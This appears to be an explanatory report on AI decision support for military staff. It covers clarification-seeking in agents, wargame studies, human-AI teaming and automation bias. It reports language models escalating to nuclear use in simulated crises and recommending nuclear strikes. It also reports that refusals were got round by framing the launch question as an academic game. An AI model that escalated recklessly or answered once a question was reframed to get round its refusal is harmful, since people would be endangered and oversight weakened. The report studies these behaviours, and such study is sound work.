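For a target success rate of 85 percent, the software sorts the 400 scores from lowest to highest and takes the 341st, called q. It then keeps every option whose confidence is at least 1 − q. If q is 0.85, the threshold is 0.15. Suppose "nearest" could mean "shortest distance", "earliest arrival" or "most battery left", and the model gives these readings confidences of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10. The first two pass, so the system asks which one the officer meant. If the confidences were 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, only the first would pass, and the system would send a drone without asking.

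This method guarantees that the options it keeps will include the one the user intended at least 85 percent of the time, averaged over many tasks. The guarantee holds only if new tasks resemble the calibration tasks, so a unit that calibrated its system in a training area couldn't rely on it in a different kind of war. The software can choose only among the options the model listed. If none of them accounts for the relay drone, the threshold can't reveal the omission.

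Liang and colleagues used 200 test tasks with GPT-4 Turbo to compare their method with KnowNo, an earlier system that also used conformal prediction. They also tried a version without the threshold, in which the model directly named the best option and any plausible alternatives.

| Method | Asked on a clear task | Asked, all tasks | Wrong when it acted without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 51.3% | 77.5% | 35.3% |
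| Introspective planning with threshold | 6.4% | 63.0% | 21.6% |
| Introspective planning, direct | 0.0% | 67.5% | 3.8% |

Each error rate covers only the tasks on which the system didn't ask for help. KnowNo acted without asking on 45 tasks and introspective planning with the threshold on 74, so at their respective error rates both made roughly 16 wrong moves in 200 tasks. The new method's main benefit over KnowNo was asking far fewer unnecessary questions. The direct version did best on both measures but had no statistical guarantee.

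In tests, newer models still sometimes ask too many or too few questions. *LHAW* (2026) gave models long tasks with some of the information removed and let them question a simulated user. A second language model looked for faults in the questions. In trials where a model asked at least one question, GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions 38 percent of the time, and Gemini models asked too little 31 percent of the time. Across all the models, the rate of asking too little was 26 percent overall and 48 percent when the task failed. Poor questioning may have caused some of those failures, but harder tasks could also have made both poor questioning and failure more likely.

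Long conversations seem to make this problem worse. *AgentAbstain* cites ClarifyMT-Bench, a test in which all ten models tended to ask too few clarifying questions, a tendency that grew as the dialogue went on. An operator who works with the same assistant for a whole shift could therefore get fewer questions just as the original instructions go out of date. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the model report its uncertainty at every step, along with its reasoning and next action. In principle this suits a changing mission better than a single check at the start, but it depends on the model noticing the change.

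Telling a model to ask when unsure doesn't solve the problem. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models given such prompts either asked about every request or asked vague questions that failed to recover the missing information. They therefore trained models with two rewards. One depends on whether the request was really ambiguous, and teaches the model when to ask. The other measures how much the user's reply helped:

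gain = log(probability of the correct answer with the reply) − log(probability without it)

If a reply raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. A reply that leaves the probability unchanged has a gain of zero. This rewards questions that obtain useful information, but it requires training examples with known correct answers, which may be hard to produce for a commander's decisions.

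### The cost of asking

Unnecessary questions take up the operator's time. If the rates for household robots carried over to an officer who gives 40 clear instructions in a shift, KnowNo would interrupt unnecessarily about 20 times, and introspective planning with the threshold about three times. An officer who gets 20 pointless questions may start answering without reading them. In software engineering, *Asking What Matters* (2026) examined 700 underspecified tasks and found that excess questions can waste effort without improving results. The irrelevant material they give the model offsets any useful information.

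How readily a system should ask for clarification depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a question takes 20 seconds and always resolves the ambiguity. If sending the wrong drone wastes 10 minutes, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a misreading exceeds 20/600, or about 3 percent. If the only risk is a badly framed photograph that takes a minute to retake, the threshold rises to 33 percent. Some mistakes, most clearly a mistaken strike, can't be undone or measured in lost minutes. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes how acting too early on a vague request can cause irreversible errors. HiL-Bench, a test described in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), penalises a model both for asking too often and for failing to refer a problem to a person.

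### What models do when the goal leaves judgement open

A goal such as "win the dispute" does not specify how much harm is acceptable. Researchers have studied how models judge this mainly by having them lead or advise countries in simulated crises.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which eight simulated countries, all played by the same model, responded to one another over 14 days by choosing from 27 types of action. The team tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, in three scenarios with ten runs each. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

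*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested later models in more elaborate games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention.

Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of the games. The models had eight ways to make concessions or surrender but never chose any of them. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of nuclear escalation, which a rule simulating accidents raised to the maximum.

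GPT-5.2 escalated much further when a game had a deadline. Payne scored actions on a scale where 450 meant tactical nuclear use and 1,000 meant all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2's median peak score was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. It lost all four open-ended games and won six of the eight with deadlines. An evaluator who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it cautious. However, Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole change.

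The rules may also have encouraged escalation. Whichever side acted more forcefully in a turn gained territory in proportion to the difference in force, and a side could win by gaining enough territory, although nuclear combat destroyed forces on both sides. League and Dawson suspect that objectives matter more than a model's general disposition. In their own wargame, two nuclear powers with a border dispute avoided war when the AI players set their own agendas, even after one of them, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the conflict turned nuclear.

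The operator seems to have stated a goal and left out the limits. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves while Payne's chose from a menu. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario to separate the two effects. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, offer another explanation, which is that published writing on nuclear strategy has much more about threats and coercion than about backing down. The explanations could both be true, since a model might rely most on that writing when its instructions give it a reason to win but none to stop.

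An experiment that stated no moral limits produced a more extreme result. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to advise a fictional nuclear power whose opponent couldn't retaliate. The prompt said the leadership expected to win, and it didn't mention civilians. In one scenario, the country was certain to win without a nuclear strike. GPT-5.2 still launched in all 30 English runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of its runs.

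When Touchent used a Japanese translation of the prompt, Sonnet's rate fell to zero in that scenario and from 93 to 17 percent in one where the two sides were evenly matched. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) proposes that a model understands a user's intent if its pattern of answers stays the same when only the wording of a request changes, and differs when the intent changes. Sonnet failed the first part of that test. GPT-5.2 was more consistent but no more restrained, launching almost every time in both languages.

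Operators can state some of the missing limits. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) used a small model, Mistral-7B, to repeat the neutral scenario from Rivera and colleagues' experiment. Instructing the model to think through ways to de-escalate cut the average escalation score by 57 percent, from 6.37 to 2.76. Giving it a short summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8 percent, which suggests that a direct instruction helped more than background knowledge. Making the model's output less random cut the score by 48 percent.

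Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but their evidence is too limited to support that conclusion. They tested one model with ten runs per setting, and they didn't measure whether the countries achieved their objectives, so the added restraint may have made those objectives harder to achieve.

### From simulated crises to real staff work

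Staff officers are more likely to ask a model to compare courses of action than to let it run a country. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to that task in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, where they asked eight models to recommend an option in 151 expert-written scenarios. They varied the country and the wording and gave each model every prompt five times, which produced 380,560 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers.

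The answers often changed when the researchers repeated a question. All five answers matched on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 percent they included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An officer who asked once would have no sign that the next answer might contradict the first. Asking again would reveal some of these changes, but consistent answers aren't necessarily good advice. Gemini was the most consistent model on these prompts and also recommended nuclear use most often.

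There are good reasons to doubt that any of these results predict the advice real staff would receive. Panda and Reddie argue that games played only by models provide data about models, not about how people behave in a crisis. A staff officer can ask follow-up questions, add facts and reject the answer. Jensen and colleagues caution that a deployed system with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the models they tested. They also had no human answers for comparison, so experts might have disagreed as much as the models did.

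Touchent's experiment also supports the objection. Several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when Touchent asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game. A launch rate from that game is little evidence of what the same model would tell an officer who asked plainly. It may be better evidence of what the model would say in planning exercises, where officers also present their questions as hypothetical.

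Küsters and Conradie accept that the simulations may not carry over to live operations, and conclude only that general-purpose models don't automatically become restrained when the stakes are high. Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, would use open-ended wargames to look for failures in models that influence decisions, but wouldn't treat a good result as proof of safety. Following this approach, a unit could test its own system, with its own documents and standing instructions, under the deadline that changed GPT-5.2's behaviour before anyone relied on the system's advice.

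## Does a person with an AI adviser decide better than either alone?

A unit that has tested its system knows roughly how often the advice is good, but not whether its officers will make better decisions with it. They may reject good advice and follow bad advice.

People who favour augmentation expect the officers to help. They argue that people and machines make different mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's. They also argue that people can cope with situations the designers never planned for, such as an enemy who parks inflatable decoys on a runway. And if a decision goes wrong, someone has to answer for it, which software can't do.

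The idea of dividing work between people and machines by their strengths goes back at least to 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control. It listed what people did better than machines, such as improvising and exercising judgement, and what machines did better, such as repetitive work and fast calculation. A designer could use the list to give each task to whichever did it better. Some entries are out of date, because software now recognises many patterns that only people could recognise then. The list also treats people's abilities as fixed, regardless of which tasks the machine leaves them.

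Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, took up that problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which is often the hardest part. The operator must watch for rare failures, which people do badly, and then take over with skills that have faded from lack of use. Bainbridge also argued that if an organisation uses a computer because it can weigh more factors more quickly than a person, a person can't retrace its decisions in time to check them.

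### How good the person has to be

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity by comparing the errors that the person, the AI and the pair make on the same set of cases:

error of the pair < the smaller of the person's error and the AI's error

An invented example shows how hard this can be. Suppose an analyst has to identify 1,000 objects in satellite images, and each has one right answer. The AI alone is right 90 percent of the time and the analyst alone 80 percent. When they work together, the analyst accepts 95 percent of the AI's correct advice and corrects 30 percent of its wrong advice. The pair's accuracy is:

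0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.855 + 0.030 = 0.885

The pair gets 885 objects right, 85 more than the analyst would alone but 15 fewer than the AI would. The pair does worse than the AI because the analyst fixes 30 of its mistakes but introduces 45 new ones. For the pair to get more than 90 percent right, the analyst would have to correct more than 45 percent of the AI's wrong advice, unless they also accepted more of its correct advice.

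The same reasoning gives a general rule. If the AI's accuracy is a, and the person corrects a share c of its wrong answers and spoils a share r of its right ones, the pair beats the AI only when:

c / r > a / (1 − a)

As the AI becomes more accurate, the analyst must be far more selective in overruling it to improve results on this measure. For an AI that is right 90 percent of the time, the ratio on the right is 9, so the analyst must be more than nine times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. At 99 percent accuracy, the ratio is 99. An analyst who rejected 5 percent of that AI's right answers would lose about 50 of them in every 1,000 cases and could fix at most 10 wrong ones.

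In this example, how much a better partnership could gain depends on how often the analyst and the AI are wrong about the same objects. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on only 2 percent of the objects, and someone who always knew which of them to believe would score 98 percent. If the analyst were wrong on every object the AI got wrong, choosing between their answers could never score above 90 percent. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) therefore includes the correlation between human and AI errors in its model of when teams succeed.

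Evidence from medicine suggests that these errors do differ. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses that doctors and AI models made for over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed the two were more accurate than doctors or AI systems alone, because their different errors cancelled out. But these groups pooled many diagnoses, and a single doctor who is shown an AI's answer may repeat its mistake.

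*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested how much an AI's stated confidence helps a person choose between their own answer and the AI's. Participants worked with AIs that were all right 66 percent of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. This was measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUC is 0.5 if the confidence is useless and 1 if it is perfect. Although the AIs were equally accurate, each 0.1 increase in AUC went with a gain of about 2 percentage points over the better of the person and the AI alone.

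### What the experiments have found

The standard benchmark is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as in military decision support.

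They expressed the results as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. The pairs scored 0.64 higher than people working alone, a fairly large improvement, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. On average, an organisation that cared only about the measured score would have done better to use the stronger one alone.

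How well the pairs did depended largely on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the pairs beat both, by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the pairs trailed it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two of the tasks.

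| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 |
| Identifying birds | 81 | 73 | 90 |

The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, so by the rule from the invented example, participants in both had to be about 2.7 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. They easily exceeded that ratio with the birds, where they must have corrected at least 63 percent of the AI's mistakes to reach 90 percent accuracy. With the hotel reviews, they spoiled more right answers than they fixed wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. That is plausible, but they didn't test it directly.

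The kind of task mattered too. The pairs did worse than the better party alone when they chose from a fixed set of options. They did somewhat better when they created something, such as a text or an image, but that gain of 0.19 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Staff work includes both kinds of task, since a planner drafts courses of action and a commander then picks one. If the pattern holds, AI is more likely to improve the drafting than the choice.

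Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) instead covers studies of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. AI agents find the studies and extract the numbers, so the analysis can update automatically as new work appears. The October 2026 run covered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Person-AI pairs again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35.

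The shortfall may not have grown since 2024, because the margins of error overlap even though the new estimate is larger. The new estimate rests on only 54 experiments, because few researchers measured the AI alone. Leaving out the eight most unusual experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20. The automated extraction could also introduce errors. A second AI from another developer checked the figures from 30 papers and found no wrong means, spreads or sample sizes, though the researchers' own checks were small.

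Vaccaro and colleagues also found that pairs did better when the person and the AI handled separate parts of a task. This is a useful addition because only three experiments in the earlier set had assigned the parts in advance. Dividing a task this way is closer to Fitts's approach than the usual arrangement, in which the machine makes a complete decision and a person reviews it. But the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways, so the division may not have caused the improvement.

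A person and a machine together can still do better than either alone when the person only reviews the machine's proposal. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), some participants managed stock using a conventional algorithm's recommendation, while others saw a language model's proposal based on that recommendation before deciding. The people with the model scored 0.534 on average, about 10 percent more than the 0.484 scored by the better of the two alternatives, a person with the algorithm or the model with the algorithm. These averages don't show that every participant improved on the model, but they are evidence against the claim that a human reviewer necessarily makes a good system worse.

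*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reasonably concludes that where answers can be checked and the AI is already stronger than people, adding a person has repeatedly made decisions worse unless someone deliberately designed how the two work together. An armed force that only adds an approval button to a strong system has probably not done that design work.

### The US Air Force trials

The best-known military evidence comes from the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, a series of US Air Force experiments in Las Vegas. In each two-week event, software teams build tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. The managers try the tools in simulated battles and tell the software teams what to change.

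The first event, in April 2025, tested tools that help a crew work out what it can do about a target. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025) reports that machine support could dramatically cut decision time and improve decisions, but gives no figures.

DASH 2, held in July 2025, concerned the choice of weapon for a target. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software responded in under ten seconds and was as accurate as the crews. One airman told DefenseScoop that the process had taken about ten minutes without the tools (*AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, 2025). Matching the crews was an achievement, because developers had written the software in only two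 weeks.

Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. No crew could read them all. At ten seconds each, 300 options would take 50 minutes, which is far longer than the crew needed to solve the problem by hand. The crew therefore depends on the software's ranking. Another figure from the trial shows why that matters: about 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid. If a tool with that rate produced 300 options, some 90 would be unusable, and the crew would need the ranking to keep them away from the top of the list. (Fixing a single algorithm would have raised the company's rate above 90 percent.)

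In DASH 3, later in 2025, crews from the United States, Canada and Britain developed whole courses of action for problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes to produce their plans, 48 percent of which were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans met that standard.

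This compares the best of several tools with ordinary crews. A fairer test would compare the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew, but the Air Force's account gives no score for the best crew or the average tool. It also doesn't say how many plans the percentages are based on.

The conditions were hard on the crews as well. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told Breaking Defense that his team had deliberately taken the crews outside their normal training (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*). Most knew air operations but had to plan with ships, satellites and cyber capabilities, and one junior participant had no experience of electronic warfare. They had to absorb about 20 pages of new material, and the organisers put them under time pressure. Their usual networks and weapons data are classified,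 so they worked with unclassified substitutes.

The software received the same material, but the company behind the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form the tool could use. The 97 percent therefore reflects the work of people who prepared the data, and a unit would have to repeat that work whenever the data changed. None of the tools was ready for operational use. Drafting courses of action is also only one of 13 steps the Air Force lists for producing an executable plan.

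It isn't clear whether the result applies to language models. Ohlund said his team had seen no hallucinations (invented or irrelevant outputs) but remained alert to them, particularly with language models that might not know military jargon. That suggests some teams may have used such models. But the Air Force hasn't identified the companies or said what kind of software achieved the 97 percent, which could equally have come from a conventional optimiser.

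A more serious gap is that there is no published score for crews using the tools. The official account of DASH 2 describes final demonstrations that compared people alone with people and machines together, but the published accuracy figure is for the software. DASH 3 has the same gap. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation for the crew's own work. Crews may have turned such drafts into better plans than the software could produce alone, or they may have changed good plans for the worse, as the participants did with the hotel reviews. We can't tell which from the published figures, so they don't show complementarity.

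Later trials have not filled the gap. In May 2026, at an event called MASH, the Air Force linked tools for three tasks, from identifying possible actions to drafting full plans. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and could now complete five or six. Some of that gain may have come from a week's practice. In *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (DefenseScoop, 2026), Ohlund said that analysis of the data was still under way and gave no accuracy results.

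In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley reports that the next DASH event compared runs with and without the tools in real time, but gives no figures for either. The event also introduced problems with no perfect answer, where crews had to weigh trade-offs. These are closer to what commanders face but harder to score. Judges can check whether an aircraft has enough fuel for a plan, but two experienced commanders may disagree about whether the target is worth the risk to the crew.

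### If the AI scores higher alone, why keep the person?

A properly conducted future trial might find that the AI alone decides better than both the crews alone and the crews with AI. According to Stassis (2026), in *‘Let the AI do it’*, Frank Kendall, a former US Air Force secretary, argued in July 2026 for acting on such a result. His argument is strong. In the invented example, keeping the analyst leads to 15 extra mistakes in every 1,000 decisions. If some of those mistakes kill people, anyone who insists on human approval has to explain why it is worth those deaths.

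The answer depends partly on how bad each kind of mistake is, but a simple score counts them all equally. Suppose the 1,000 pieces of advice are recommendations to strike, and 100 are wrong. At the same rates as before, an officer with a veto stops 30 wrong strikes and refuses 45 sound ones. The officer is less accurate than the machine, but a refused strike can often wait for more evidence, while a strike on the wrong house can't be undone. The veto is worthwhile if carrying out a wrong strike is more than 1.5 times as bad as refusing a sound one (45 divided by 30). Many people would say it is far worse than that.

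But a programmer could also make the software more cautious by having it withhold any recommendation below a certain confidence. If the software's confidence helps predict whether it is right, this might stop the same 30 strikes with fewer drawbacks. The unequal harm of mistakes is therefore a reason to make the whole system cautious, but it justifies a human veto only if the officer can spot errors that a stricter threshold would miss.

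Officers are most likely to do that when they have information the software lacks, like the drone operators who had wind warnings in Ji and colleagues' trials. An officer may know from a phone call that a school has moved into a building the database still lists as a barracks. A trial that gives the officer and the software the same 20 pages leaves out this advantage. It is a reason to keep a person even when the software scores very high on tests, but only where people have such information and can act on it.

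The claim that people handle unexpected situations better is weaker than it sounds. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the AI is right 90 percent of the time in familiar conditions and 50 percent in unfamiliar ones, while the person scores 80 and 70 percent. If one case in ten is unfamiliar, the AI is still right more often overall, 86 percent of the time against the person's 79. Giving the person only the unfamiliar cases would raise the total to 88 percent, but someone has to recognise which cases those are, and the person has to be good at them. The DASH 3 crews were not at their best outside their training. A battle manager's experience with fighter aircraft may help a lot when an enemy tries a new air tactic but hardly at all when the problem is a satellite.

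People will also lose whatever advantage they have if they stop practising. Bainbridge's warning about fading skills applies to any unit that expects its staff to take over when an enemy jams the network. Most experiments are too short to detect the decline, and Vaccaro and colleagues note that their averages don't measure how working with AI affects skills over time. A commander might reasonably have staff plan some missions by hand, accepting slower or slightly worse plans so that they can still do the work when the AI is unavailable.

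Choices about what to value don't depend on the machine's score. Showing that a plan is feasible doesn't settle how much danger to civilians or the unit's own pilots the objective justifies. Commanders could decide some of this beforehand by setting limits and weights in the software, which would let them control the values without approving each plan. But they can't foresee every trade-off, and often no rule covers the hardest cases.

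Someone must be responsible for a strike, however accurate the software is, but that could be the commander who decided to use the system and set its limits rather than the officer who approved the individual target. Law and policy may still require that officer's judgement for other reasons. It is unfair to put an officer at the end of the process to take the blame for an error they had no means of finding.

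Some people hold that a machine should never decide to kill a human being, even if it would make fewer mistakes, so accuracy figures can't refute their view. The officers who run DASH haven't settled where such limits should lie. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron that hosts the trials, says that a human will always make the final decision. Ohlund expects the experiments to help future leaders see where to limit the machine on ethical grounds. He also describes a shift toward humans "on the loop", by which he means that the computer makes and ranks all the recommendations and a person makes the final decisions. Under the usual definition, that person is still in the loop, but has much less left to decide.

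The main practical argument against keeping a person in the decision is speed. *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) reports experts' concern about enemy AI agents that are fast and reckless and may not operate under the same oversight. If a missile will arrive in ten seconds and an officer needs twenty to approve the defence, the missile will hit the ship first. But in airstrike planning, the DASH 3 crews took about 19 minutes to write a plan and the software took less than one. A crew that spent nine minutes checking the software's plan would still finish in about half the time.

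## Why do trained people accept wrong advice?

Those nine minutes of checking help only if the crew notices what is wrong with the plan. Automation bias can prevent that in two ways. The crew may follow wrong advice, which researchers call a commission error, or miss something because the software didn't flag it, which they call an omission error.

### False fires and missed gauges

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied both kinds of error in work with NASA in the 1990s. In *Automation Bias*, they and their colleagues had pilots of highly computerised aircraft fly simulated routes with opportunities for each kind. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning display falsely indicated an engine fire. Although the pilots had been reminded during preparation that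 five other indicators could confirm a fire, virtually all of them shut down an engine.

The pilots may have doubted their own grasp of the situation rather than trusted the display blindly. Aviation Today suggests that this can happen to a pilot who hasn't been following events closely. Some may also have acted out of caution, because losing one engine is usually survivable and ignoring a real fire may not be. But the other indicators would have shown them that there was no fire.

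Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes a more controlled experiment with 80 students. They used a computer joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while they watched a set of gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could fail but said the gauges and map were always right.

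Of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave wrong instructions on another six. On average, students with the aid overlooked 2.44 of the six events it missed, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and 23 percent of them followed all six. All the students with the aid could have checked each instruction elsewhere on the same screen.

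Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. An organisation that looked only at the total would keep the aid, and that might be the right decision, but the aid would also introduce a kind of mistake that people working by hand almost never made.

### Why people stop checking

Divided attention is part of the explanation. The joystick task never paused, so checking a gauge took attention away from it, and students could rely on the aid instead. The desire to save effort probably matters too, although this experiment gives little direct support for that. Students with the aid found the work as difficult as those without it, said they tried as hard, and were no better at tracking the target.

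A good record also discourages checking. If an aid is right 99 percent of the time and its errors are unrelated, an operator has about a 60 percent chance of seeing no error in the first 50 recommendations. After 50 checks that found nothing, another feels like a waste of time, but the chance of an error is still 1 percent. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more over-reliance errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

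More accurate software can still be worth having. If a system makes 10 errors and the operator catches half, five get through. If a better system makes four errors and a more trusting operator catches only one, three get through. But the operator catches a smaller share of the errors, which matters a great deal if conditions change and the system starts to fail more often.

Knowing that a system is fallible doesn't make people check it. Students in Skitka's study estimated that about 18 percent of the aid's instructions were wrong, when the true figure was 6 percent, but they still followed most of the wrong ones. According to the correlations in the report, students who gave higher estimates made fewer errors, although the report's text describes the opposite relationship.

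Students also made more errors if they felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task. To test whether a second person would help, Skitka ran another experiment with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. The pairs did no better, perhaps because each member assumed that the other was watching. On average, participants missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions.

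In targeting, several people review a file before a strike, so it matters whether they check it independently. If three reviewers each independently catch half of all errors, one error in eight gets past all of them. If the second and third trust the first instead of checking, half of the errors get through, even though three people signed the file.

Reviewers can also miss an error because it matches what they already believe. Anna Greipl's *Deciding with AI Systems* (Lieber Institute, 2025) gives the example of software that looks for threats by analysing how people walk. It may flag a disabled civilian as a threat because their gait or walking aid was missing from its training data. An officer who also finds the movement suspicious has no reason to look again.

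Time pressure probably strengthens all of these tendencies. The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes "accept-and-forget thinking", in which leaders assume that the machine has already vetted information that reaches them quickly. That is plausible, but few of the experiments here separate the effect of time pressure from that of task difficulty.

### Changing a decision to kill

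The students could have checked the aid against their gauges. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond to advice they cannot check. They ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and another 423 online.

1. The participant saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each. A symbol on each image marked the people there as enemies or civilians.
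2. One image reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried.
3. A robot, which had introduced itself as fallible, agreed or disagreed.
4. The participant could change the answer, and then decided whether to fire a missile.

The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed, participants changed their answer 58 percent of the time in the laboratory and 67 percent online. In those cases, accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 percent online, where it was worse than chance. The results were similar whether the robot was in the room or on a screen, and making it more humanlike had only a small effect.

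Deferring was understandable, because participants had only a faint memory to go on, and their average confidence in their first answer was about 55 out of 100. Those who were less sure changed their minds more often. The online participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, which would be a good reason to defer, but they had no evidence for that rating. They never learned whether an answer was right, so they couldn't discover that the advice was worthless.

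Holbrook and colleagues point out that the task doesn't resemble real military procedures and say that future studies should use people with relevant expertise. The results show that people defer readily when they are unsure and can't verify the advice, but not how often an analyst with the original image and ten minutes to check it would defer.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a task with answers they could usually check. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a randomly right or wrong suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

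Participants switched their answers 23 percent of the time. Random advice on a question with two answers differs from a person's answer about half the time, so they probably switched in nearly half of those cases. They switched about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds both gave them less time and obscured the aircraft more, so either change could have caused the increase.

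The estimated chance that people would change their answer on an AI's advice was 20 percent for those with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with some, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this to mean that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects it. These figures alone can't establish that, because half of the advice was right, and someone who rarely switches may be rejecting good advice. There is better evidence from people who had done badly in the practice rounds, whose use of the algorithm's suggestions became more accurate as their AI background increased, from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent.

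People who were better at the task were also less willing to change their answers. Participants who got every practice aircraft right changed their answer on an AI's advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right.

### What training changes

Soldiers and pilots differ from the general public. Kahn and colleagues gave the same aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young people from the earlier survey who had attended university. For the main comparison, they used the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the algorithm's answer.

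When the algorithm was wrong, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8 percent of the time and civilians 18 percent. (The paper's more prominent figures, 3.9 and 9.0 percent, appear to be shares of all rounds, including those with correct advice.) Cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, as careful users should, while civilians made almost no distinction. Military training may be responsible, but the cadets took the test three years after the civilians and differed from them in many ways the analysis couldn't adjust for. The test covered only commission errors.

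Cadets might simply have been less willing to take any advice. Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is rejecting an algorithm's advice despite good reason to follow it. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, and conclude that aversion was much more common than bias.

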